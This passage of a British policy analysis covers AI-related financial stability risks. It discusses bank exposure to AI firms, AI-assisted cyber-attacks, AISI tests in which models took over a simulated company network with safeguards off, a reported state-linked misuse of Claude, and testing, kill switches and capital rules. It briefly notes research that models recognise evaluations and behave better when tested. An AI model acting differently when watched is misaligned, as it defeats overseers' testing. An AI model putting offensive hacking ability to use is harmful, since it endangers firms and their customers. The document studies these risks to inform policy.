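The headline totals cover the whole world, so they cannot show how badly a crash would hurt British lenders. Much more detailed figures would be needed:

- **Bank lending by final tenant.** A loan to a developer, a loan to a private credit fund and a loan to Oracle may all depend on OpenAI paying its bills. Supervisors would need to add up each bank's loans on that basis, including credit it has promised but not yet paid out.
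- **Holders of data-centre bonds.** British insurers and pension funds can probably wait out a fall in prices, while a fund that has borrowed to buy the same bonds may have to sell.
- **The terms of hyperscalers' guarantees.** A payment due in 2040 is much less dangerous than one that falls due as soon as a tenant leaves. The $4tn total does not distinguish between them.
- **Hedge funds' borrowing across all their banks.** Each bank can see what it has lent to a fund, but the danger depends on the fund's total debts and on whether the same fund owns both AI shares and gilts.

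The first of these matters most. If UK banks' worst plausible losses on everything linked to AI were less than a year's profits, a crash would hurt Britain mainly through pensions and lower spending. If the losses were several times larger and a few banks bore most of them, the comparison with 2008 would be much more convincing.

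## AI-assisted cyber-attacks as a threat to the financial system

A bank with plenty of capital still cannot make payments if its computers stop working. In Zurich, Bailey said that cyber-attacks were already a prominent risk and that frontier AI had increased it.

The first half of this claim is uncontroversial. The FSB (2024) told G20 ministers that digital technology lets shocks spread faster between industries and countries. The Bank of England had made the second half of the claim before Bailey spoke in Zurich. Its July financial stability report found that progress in AI had brought "a significant increase" in the risks from cyber and operational weaknesses, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). Neither Bailey nor that passage gives a figure for the increase.

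### How an attack on one firm spreads

Most cyber-attacks hurt only the victim and its customers. If a small lender's website goes down for a day, other lenders carry on as usual. An attack threatens the financial system when other firms depend on the victim and cannot quickly replace it, or when people start to lose confidence in firms that were not attacked.

Shared suppliers are one source of this dependence. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 1% chance a year of an attack that stops its services for a day. If they run separate systems, one bank goes down every five years on average, and the other 19 keep working. If all 20 rent the same software from one supplier, and the supplier has the 1% chance, each bank has the same number of outages on average, but all 20 go down on the same day, about once a century. Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so only someone looking at all the banks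 together can see the danger.

Halted payments can also cause trouble at other banks, because banks use the money they receive to pay others. Suppose five banks each send £200m to a sixth in the morning and expect similar sums back by the afternoon. If an attack leaves the sixth bank able to receive payments but not send them, £1bn is stuck in its account. The other five may have to delay their own payments, even though nobody has lost any money. A central bank can lend them cash for the day, so a short interruption is usually manageable.

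Something like this happened in November 2023, when ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, hit the American securities business of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). There is no sign that AI was involved. The business could not settle its trades in US government bonds normally, and for a time it owed $9bn, many times its own capital, to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled them. Its parent, the world's largest bank by assets, put in money to cover the debt, and the bond market kept working. A firm of the same size without such a parent could have left BNY Mellon waiting for the money.

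Corrupted records would be harder to deal with than an outage. Suppose an attacker alters account balances for three weeks before anybody notices. The bank can restore its last clean copy, but if it handles 2 million payments a day, it then has to reconstruct 42 million of them, and it does not know exactly what it owes until it finishes. Other banks and customers will already have spent much of the money from those payments.

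Loss of confidence could then spread to banks with no technical problem. A bank with £100bn of deposits might hold £20bn in cash and central bank reserves. If its customers see people locked out of their accounts at a rival and withdraw a quarter of their deposits as a precaution, the bank needs £25bn. The Bank of England can lend the missing £5bn against the bank's mortgages and other loans, provided it trusts the records of what those loans are worth. An attack on those records is especially dangerous because it also weakens the usual remedy for a bank run.

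### Bailey's letter to the G20

Bailey had set out the cyber risk more formally in a letter he wrote as FSB chair to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. The FSB published the letter on 31 August, as the group met in Asheville, North Carolina. In its press release, the FSB (2026) described frontier AI's potential effect on cyber risk as "the most immediate concern".

The Next Web's headline, *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, went further than the FSB did. The FSB's phrase comes in a passage about frontier AI, and the release does not rank cyber-attacks above the FSB's other concerns, such as private credit. Bailey was also cautious in his letter, writing that frontier AI "may" be able to change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", and that this "could undermine market confidence system-wide", especially because so many firms rely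 on a few suppliers, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026).

Speed and scale are easy enough to understand. The economics may matter more. An attack is worth trying for a criminal when

chance of success × payment > cost of the attempt

If the payment would be £100,000 and an attempt takes £20,000 of skilled work, the chance of success has to be above 20% for the attack to be profitable. If AI cuts the cost to £200, the chance only has to be above 0.2%. Many small companies then become worth attacking, including some that supply banks.

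The Next Web reported that Bailey also warned that many countries have no system for managing how their financial firms deploy advanced AI. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* makes a similar point about missing rules. This affects Britain too, because a London bank may depend on a supplier or a branch in one of those countries. But rules on deployment would do little to stop criminals, who would ignore them.

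The letter listed the cyber threat alongside weaknesses in government debt markets, private credit and share prices. In its summary, the FSB warned of a disorderly market correction that could spread across borders and said that frontier AI had "further complicated" the picture. The Bank had been more explicit in July, when, according to AJ Bell, it warned that several problems had become more likely to reach a crisis point at the same time.

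A cyber-attack could make a market fall worse by blocking payments, which would force sales by funds that could have paid. Suppose share prices drop and a hedge fund has to send its lender £50m by noon. The fund has the money, but its bank is under attack and cannot send it, so the lender sells the fund's government bonds. A hostile state can also wait for a bad day in the markets to attack, so multiplying the chance of a crash by the chance of an attack would underestimate the chance of both happening together.

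### What AI models have done in tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. It also launched Project Glasswing, an initiative costing more than $100m, in which those organisations used the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The model found thousands of serious flaws, and in May Bailey asked Anthropic to brief the FSB about them, according to The Next Web.

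Companies have an interest in describing their products as extraordinarily powerful, so independent tests are more useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* the same month and called the model "a step up" from earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack a well-defended one.

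AISI then spent five months building a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The numbers below are from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

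| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it took control | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The sample is small, but a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

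Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real bank. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop customers from hacking with its models.
- The network had automated protection, but no security staff and no AI system responding to the attack.
- One standard security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
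- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. These differences could bias the result either way, because cloud services might have added defences, while a large company's old systems and careless employees usually help an attacker. AISI thought the model could have done better with a bigger budget or human guidance.

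The lack of security staff in the test matters most for banks. A large bank has people watching its network day and night, and 15 hours is a long time for an attack to go unnoticed. The test is therefore better evidence of the risk to a medium-sized supplier with nobody on duty overnight than of the direct risk to the bank it supplies. The bank is still at risk, however, if it cannot operate without the supplier.

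The safeguards affect how soon criminals could do the same. Criminals cannot simply buy the version that AISI tested, but they can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. If a lag of six to ten months applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open model of similar ability would appear between May and September 2027. This is only a rough guide, because AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will match this year's biggest jumps.

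### The forecast for 2028

Six days before Bailey's lecture, the NCSC published its annual review. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts normally use "highly likely" to mean a chance of roughly 80–90%.

Critical national infrastructure includes hospitals, electricity and water as well as finance, so the forecast could come true without any bank being involved. It could also come true if the attack failed or caused little damage. The forecast supports Bailey's claim that attackers will use AI against essential services, but it is much weaker evidence that they will stop the payment system.

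In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the same review, the NCSC says AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. This closely matches Bailey's letter, though the two are not fully independent, since the Bank of England works closely with the NCSC.

The review also covers a 2025 attack that stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories and, according to the company, led to direct costs of about £196m. The NCSC said the attack contributed to Britain's weak growth of 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. A carmaker can make up some of its lost production later, but if a bank's late payments cause others to miss theirs, the bank cannot undo that.

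### Real attacks so far

Until the autumn, attackers were doing much less with models than the models could do in tests. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software companies were issuing security fixes at record rates in September, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It cautioned against exaggerating this, because the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So the effect on the economics of attacks that Bailey described in August has started to appear, but the attacks the NCSC describes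 do not yet involve the kind of original security research that AISI saw in its tests.

Evidence about AI-assisted attacks on financial firms is limited. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including financial institutions. The group succeeded in a small number of cases, but Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was a bank. There is no well-documented public case of an AI-assisted attack that halted a bank's payments or corrupted its accounts.

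That is mildly reassuring, but banks rarely publicise attacks that they stop, and a victim may not know whether its attacker used AI. The Bank of England also says little about its own cyber defences. When a Daily Mail writer called them unsophisticated, Bailey (2026) replied in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that this was "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous", and added that the Bank does not discuss them in detail. This policy is sensible for a central bank, but it prevents the public from checking his claim.

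### Doubts about the size of the threat

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's models in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that the improvement in exploiting known flaws was real and large, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical improvement in finding new flaws was unclear.

The problem with the second is that Project Glasswing both gave organisations a better model and greatly increased what they spent on looking for flaws. Suppose 10 researchers find 100 flaws a month. If their employer gives them a new AI model and hires another 90 researchers, and the 100 of them find 1,000 flaws a month, each researcher still finds 10. Discoveries have risen tenfold, even though the model has contributed nothing. To measure the model's effect, somebody would need to compare the number of flaws found for the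 same money with and without it.

Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. This argument was fair in June but is weaker now, because GPT-5.5 had only recently been released, attackers need time to adopt new tools, and the NCSC has since reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Epoch's review also predates both models that defeated Zero Energy. Its point about spending still applies to any count of newly discovered flaws, including the record number of fixes this summer.

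Defenders use AI too. DSIT and NCSC's post *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes how government departments have been trying out frontier models in their own cyber defence. It also says that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in the real world. This caveat applies to defensive uses as well, because a model that protects a simulated network well may do worse on a bank's 30-year-old payment software.

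### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. This might be true at banks because they have more to lose from an AI agent's mistakes. A criminal loses very little if their agent accidentally crashes a victim's server, but a bank causes its own outage if its agent wrongly decides that the payment system is under attack and shuts it down. Banks therefore have good reason to make people approve what their agents do, which slows the agents down.

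AI may help defenders more than attackers, because attackers can no longer use a flaw against customers who have installed the software company's fix. Software contains a limited number of serious flaws, so defenders with good enough models might eventually remove most of them, as long as programmers don't add new ones just as fast.

Much depends on how quickly companies install security patches. Publishing a patch also gives attackers a clue about the flaw. Suppose a bank takes 30 days to test and install a patch, and attackers need 20 days to learn how to exploit the flaw. The bank is then exposed for 10 days, the difference shown in the last column below.

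| Situation | Bank installs after | Attackers ready after | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 days | 20 days | 10 |
| Only attackers speed up | 30 days | 2 days | 28 |
| Both speed up | 2 days | 2 days | 0 |

The same technology could therefore leave a bank almost three times as exposed as before, or safer than it has ever been. The biggest banks can probably get close to the bottom row. Their smaller suppliers may stay in the middle row for years, which is another reason the FSB worries about shared suppliers.

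Incident data should settle the argument, but the best-known British figures are not good enough. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC helped with 337 incidents and rated 80 of them nationally significant. The year before, the figures were 429 and 204, according to Parliament's research office, POST. Taken literally, these figures would mean that serious attacks fell by 61% while AI improved enormously.

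The NCSC's count of 80 nationally significant incidents for the whole year is hard to believe. In April 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the number of such incidents remained "fairly steady", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’* reported. At the previous year's rate, there would already have been about 130 by then. The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, in which case the two years are not comparable.

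Even a consistent count of successful attacks would not be enough, because

successful attacks = attempts × share that succeed

If AI doubles the number of attempted attacks and better defences halve the share that succeed, the number of successful attacks stays the same. Data on attempts would reveal these changes. The time between the release of a software fix and the first attack on the flaw it repairs would show how much faster attackers had become. For financial stability, the most useful figures would be the number of hours for which attacks interrupted payments and the number of financial firms affected through the same supplier. If attempts keep rising through 2027 but those two figures do not, defenders will be at least keeping up.

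The worst attacks are so rare that supervisors could learn little about them even from good data. If AI tripled the yearly chance of an attack that shuts down several big banks, from 1% to 3%, the chance of going ten years without one would fall from 90% to 74%. A quiet decade would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had not grown, and supervisors would learn more from attacks that came close, such as the one on ICBC.

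## What central banks and governments should do

Supervisors need reports of near misses to learn from them. In Zurich, Bailey called for better reporting, monitoring and investigation of AI incidents, and for more testing of models before and after release. He also said the tests might show that people need more ways to intervene, EconoTimes reported.

The Bank of England supervises banks and insurers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so Bailey was mostly asking others to act. He had asked governments more directly in September, Lyon (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*.

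### Testing, incident reports and off switches

Tests before release are good at finding out what a model can do, such as breaking into a company network, but bad at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, the chance that 10,000 test tasks miss it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do the harmful thing about 100 times a day. Customers also connect models to software that the testers never saw. Bailey is therefore right to want testing after release as well.

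Tests can also make a model look safer than it is if the model recognises them and behaves better. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance.

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from incidents. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty. AI developers have less reason to report mistakes, because a report could lead to a lawsuit or a fall in the share price. A good reporting system would probably make AI look more dangerous at first, because more incidents would become known.

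Central banks and governments already have incidents to study. The Bank of England said in its November stability report that recent ones had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

Bailey's "kill switch" is the simplest form of human intervention. The Bank has been exploring such switches for AI trading systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). One might have helped Knight Capital, an American broker, in August 2012, when faulty software sent large numbers of unintended orders to the stock market. The software did not involve AI, but Knight lost about $440m in 45 minutes. British rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

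Turning off an AI system can also cause harm. If AI agents place 60% of the buy orders in a falling market and their owners stop them all, sellers are left with 40% of the orders. If 20 banks rent the same model and somebody shuts it down, all 20 lose it at once, much as they would after an attack on the supplier. Banks therefore need staff or older software that can take over, and need to practise the changeover. Nobody can remotely shut down an open-weight model that a criminal has already downloaded.

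Bailey thinks authorities should understand and control powerful AI before they regulate it (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). This is sensible up to a point, because a rule needs a measurable standard. But testers need access to the models, and Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers to grant it voluntarily. A developer with something to hide could refuse, so reliable testing may itself require a law.

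### Does public trust make AI companies behave well?

Bailey also linked these proposals to markets. In his view, people will have confidence in AI if they know that somebody can reliably step in, and AI companies need that confidence to sell their products and justify their share prices.

The November sell-off partly supports him, because it suggests that public hostility to data centres can affect share prices. But better testing of models would not lower anyone's electricity bill, so it would not have won over many voters who rejected data centres.

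People also use AI without trusting it. Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Bailey's argument is more convincing for business customers, because a bank that lets an AI agent make payments could lose far more from a mistake than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

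The bigger difficulty is that a failure at one AI company can reduce the public's trust in all of them. Suppose there are five AI developers of equal size, and one could spend £30m on extra tests that would save the industry an expected £100m in lost sales. If the five would share the loss equally, the developer would save itself only £20m, so it does not run the tests. All five would be better off if a rule required each to run such tests.

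Even a company that would bear most of the damage itself may risk misleading a regulator. Boeing depends on passengers' trust, yet its employees misled the American regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20bn. An honest test can also harm a company in the short run if it reveals a serious fault just before a share offering.

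Bailey's argument therefore works better as a case for common rules than as a reason to expect companies to regulate themselves. It also helps answer the complaint that safety rules only cost the industry money.

### What the Bank can do itself

The Bank has much more power over the users of AI than over its developers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank's supervisory arm, can ask banks which models they use, how they test them and which senior managers are responsible for them. By combining the answers, the PRA can see whether many banks depend on the same model, which no single bank would know.

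This matters more as firms let AI agents act without asking a person first. The FPC warned that many agents responding to similar information could make markets more volatile and cash harder to find, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). For example, if 30 funds use agents built on the same model, one alarming news story could lead all 30 to sell the same bonds within seconds, even if each fund's own risk controls worked as intended.

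The Bank can also gain some power over AI suppliers, but only if the Treasury designates them as critical third parties. Since January 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate any company whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the company's services to financial firms, demand information and require tests. This would cover a cloud company or AI developer that many banks rely on, but it would not allow the Bank to block the release of a dangerous model to users outside the financial sector.

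Stress tests are the Bank's main way of anticipating risks. The details below come from Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

| Exercise | What it examines | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private-markets scenario, due to finish in 2027 | How banks, funds and investors affect one another in a global downturn | AI share values fall and AI development is held back, as part of a wider shock |
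| Operational resilience test, 2027 | Whether financial firms could cope with cyber incidents and disrupted services | The Bank will include threats from frontier AI |
| Next system-wide scenario | Not decided | AI turmoil is one option |

The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate if several cyber incidents happened at once. This could be valuable because the authorities may never have had to decide quickly whose problem to deal with first.

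### An AI shock as the next system-wide scenario

On 21 October Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg story saying that the Bank was considering AI turmoil as one option for its next system-wide exploratory scenario. The story cited three unnamed people. One said no decision had been made, and another said there were other candidates. Officials were worried about AI agents selling together, cyber weaknesses and a collapse in AI share prices, but it was not clear which of these a scenario would cover.

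A system-wide scenario examines what happens when everybody reacts to a shock at the same time, whereas an ordinary stress test checks whether each bank could survive a given shock. The Bank describes the shock, and banks, insurers and funds report what they would sell, whom they would ask for cash and whom they would refuse to lend to. The Bank then adds up the responses and can ask the firms to respond again to the market conditions their own plans would create.

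The exercise is useful because it adds up firms' plans. If four funds each plan to sell £5bn of bonds, but the likely buyers could take only £8bn in total, the funds can't all carry out their plans, even though each plan would have looked reasonable alone. In the Bank's first such exercise, which covered about 50 firms and ended in November 2024, some funds expected to borrow more in a crisis than banks were willing to lend them.

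The current exercise has a similar purpose. The Bank of England wants to understand how firms' behaviour under stress might interact in private markets, according to the record of the FPC's December 2025 meeting. The scenario is a shock to world trade and supply that causes a deep recession. It is almost certainly the one Lyon (2026) describes in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, in which inflation soars and UK output collapses.

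Even a good exercise on AI would leave a lot unanswered. The Bank could not use it to estimate how likely a crash is, because the Bank chooses the shock. The exercise also depends on managers predicting their own behaviour, and a manager who plans to buy when prices fall may be too frightened to do so. Managers may be even worse at predicting what their AI agents would do, so the Bank would probably have to run the agents in a simulated market instead of surveying their owners.

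Some of the important participants are also abroad. The Bank can invite an American private credit fund to take part, but it would struggle to make a data-centre developer in Texas explain how it would repay its loans. These exercises are slow. The Bank launched its private-markets exercise in December 2025 and will finish it in 2027. If an AI exercise began after that and took as long, its results would arrive in 2028 or 2029, and a crash could happen before then.

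The Bank should therefore choose an AI shock for the next scenario, but it should start finding out now which loans depend on the same few AI companies. This mostly requires collecting data.

### Raising interest rates against a bubble

Central bankers have argued for decades about whether to raise interest rates when they suspect a bubble or limit the damage after it bursts.

Ben Bernanke (2002), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in *Asset-Price "Bubbles" and Monetary Policy* against raising interest rates to deflate a bubble. He doubted that a central bank could identify a bubble reliably, and thought that interest rates were the wrong tool even if it could. A small rise would not deter investors who expected shares to gain 20% in a year, while a rise big enough to deter them would also hurt every other borrower. He preferred to use regulation to keep banks sound, and interest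 rates to manage inflation and employment.

Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe (2002), at the Bank for International Settlements, argued the opposite in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*. They pointed out that dangerous booms can develop while inflation is low, so a central bank that watches only inflation may act too late. They also thought bubbles were easier to spot than critics claimed, because rapid growth in both lending and asset prices had often preceded banking crises. A central bank could respond to that combination without knowing the right price of a share.

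The financial crisis strengthened their case, because cleaning up afterwards was enormously expensive. Jeremy Stein, another Federal Reserve governor, added in 2013 that raising interest rates "gets in all of the cracks". Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for everybody, whereas a rule for banks can push risky loans into funds it does not cover.

The problem is the cost. In a £3tn economy, a rate rise that lowered output by 0.5% for two years would cost £30bn. If the crash it was meant to prevent would cost £150bn, the rise is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of the crash by at least

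£30bn / £150bn = 20 percentage points

*Cost-benefit analysis of leaning against the wind* (Svensson, 2017) concluded that the costs of raising interest rates to reduce the risk of a financial crisis were usually much larger than the benefits. *Leaning against the Wind and Crisis Risk* (Schularick, ter Steege and Ward, 2021) examined many countries over a long period and found that raising rates during a boom was more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one.

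Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, left room for using interest rates in some cases when she spoke about financial stability in July 2014. Andy Haldane of the Bank of England made a similar point that day, saying monetary policy should be only a last resort, according to ForexLive (2014).

The argument against using interest rates is even stronger for Britain today, because most of the AI shares that worry Bailey are American and their prices depend far more on the Federal Reserve's rates than on the Bank of England's. If the Monetary Policy Committee raised its rate from 4% to 5% to restrain Nvidia's share price, British homeowners would face higher mortgage payments, with little effect on the shares.

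Limiting the damage after a crash could also be difficult. An interest rate of 4% leaves room for cuts, but the Bank expects inflation of about 5% by the middle of 2027. A crash would reduce inflation by making people spend less, though perhaps not fast enough for the committee to cut rates as quickly as it would like.

### Tighter rules for lending and capital

The middle course is to limit risky borrowing directly. The 2016 BIS lecture presented creating the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) as a major improvement in how Britain manages the financial cycle. In 2014, the committee had limited loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of lenders' new mortgages. This restrained the riskiest borrowing without raising the cost of borrowing to build a factory.

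There is no equally simple rule for AI. Investors bought most of their AI shares without borrowing from a British bank, and many of the loans for data centres come from bond investors and private credit funds.

The FPC's best-known tool, the countercyclical buffer, would do little either. The committee has kept it at 2%, partly because British households and companies do not have much debt. At that rate, a bank must hold about £20m of extra capital against £1bn of ordinary business loans in Britain. For loans abroad, the bank usually applies the rate set in the borrower's country. The American rate is zero, so raising the British rate would make bank loans more expensive for companies in Britain without affecting loans to companies in America.

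A better-targeted option is for the FPC to use its power to order banks to hold more capital against loans to other financial firms. If supervisors found that several banks had lent heavily to funds that depend on the same AI tenants, extra capital against those loans would protect the banks and make the lending less attractive. Some of the lending would move to lenders outside the committee's reach, but losses on it would then be less likely to stop British banks from making payments.

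### The Bank's own easing

Bailey blamed fading memories of the financial crisis for some of the pressure to relax rules, but 17 days later his committee announced proposals to lower banks' capital requirements.

The Bank of England began easing capital rules in December 2025 by cutting its capital benchmark, the first reduction in British banks' requirements since the 2008 crisis, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. The change takes effect in 2027, and the Bank estimates that it still leaves banks £60bn above their minimum requirements, the BBC reported. In July 2026 the Bank planned a broader reform while warning of growing risks (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*).

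The November proposals would lower major banks' requirements for Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses while a bank is still operating. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the cut at about half a percentage point, while Reuters puts it at about 0.3 points. For a bank with £200bn of risk-weighted assets, half a point is £1bn, which would support about £7.7bn of risk-weighted lending at a capital ratio of 13%. The Bank of England thinks its wider reforms could release £175bn of lending capacity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). But banks could also use the spare capital for dividends or share buybacks.

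There is a reasonable case for the change, since British banks have passed severe stress tests and some of the requirements overlap. The PRA will also consider lowering minimum requirements on domestic lending to offset the 2% buffer. The same amount of capital might do more good in the buffer, because the FPC can release the buffer in a crisis, whereas a bank cannot safely use capital that it needs to meet a minimum. City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat* reported that Bailey called last December's cut a sensible reflection of conditions.

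The timing is harder to defend, because the FPC is easing capital rules while it says that several risks have become more likely to hit at once. In April Bailey warned that financial stability policy risked becoming pro-cyclical, according to headlines collected by Metals Mine (2026). A pro-cyclical policy loosens rules in good times, when banks least need the help, and tightens them after losses. Britain would lose some extra lending for a year or two if the FPC delayed the easing, but if it goes ahead and AI debts then turn bad, banks will have paid out some of the money they need. Waiting looks better, although half a percentage point of capital will not determine whether a large bank survives.

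### Critics on both sides

Bailey told a London conference in September that financial firms say regulation has gone too far, while other critics say it has not gone far enough (Scottish Financial News, *Andrew Bailey warns populism a ‘serious challenge’ to Bank of England’s independence*). He also said some critics think central banks are "too close to financial interests" (AJ Bell, *Central banks face "serious challenge" from populism*). The Bank of England could be too strict about some things and too lax about others, so criticism from both sides does not prove that it has the balance right.

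The complaint that the Bank of England has been too lax on AI is fairly persuasive. In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, accused the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. More than three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests, guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer rules apply to AI, and the first designations of critical AI and cloud suppliers. The Treasury had gained the power to designate suppliers a year earlier but had not yet used it.

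Waiting to write detailed rules made some sense, because rules written in 2023 would have covered chatbots rather than agents that trade, and existing rules already hold a bank responsible for what its software does. But neither point is a reason to postpone tests. The 2027 operational resilience test will meet part of the committee's request, more than a year after the committee made it.

Critics who think rules hold back growth have focused on capital. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, whose members would gain from looser rules, claimed that the rules had led the industry to accumulate up to £54bn of extra capital, City AM reported. In July 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said that regulation in too many areas was a "boot on the neck" of business. Banks could lend against capital they don't need to hold. But major banks have recently earned returns of about 17% on their shareholders'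 money, so they could also support more loans by paying out slightly less to shareholders.

Hunt (2026), in *Bank of England governor opens door to ‘simplifying’ financial rulebook*, reports that in July Bailey was open to a simpler rulebook and distanced himself from calls to cap financial firms' profits. Rules can be simplified without being weakened. Dropping a form that duplicates another saves money at no risk, while a lower capital requirement leaves firms with less capital to absorb losses. It would help if the Bank reported simplifications separately from changes that weaken the rules.

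### International principles or a British law

The British government has taken a similar position to Bailey's. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The first three closely match Bailey's requests for intervention, incident reporting and testing. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

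Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

Britain has good reasons to seek international agreement first. The leading developers are American, Britain produces only about 3% of the world's output, and a company that disliked a strict British law could release its best models elsewhere. A cyber-attack or market crash that starts abroad would still affect London. Bailey could help secure an agreement as chair of the Financial Stability Board.

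Principles are not binding. International standards for bank capital have worked fairly well since 1988 because governments wrote them into law and supervisors enforced them. The G20 also includes the United States and China, so the compact may have to be vague for everyone to sign it.

Britain could enforce a duty to report serious incidents on its own, though a licence for training frontier models would be hard to enforce alone. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents since August 2025. A short British law could require the same reports, name an independent body to investigate them and give the AI Security Institute the right to test models sold in Britain. This would cost developers little, since they already prepare such reports for the EU, and Burnham could show the G20 a working example.
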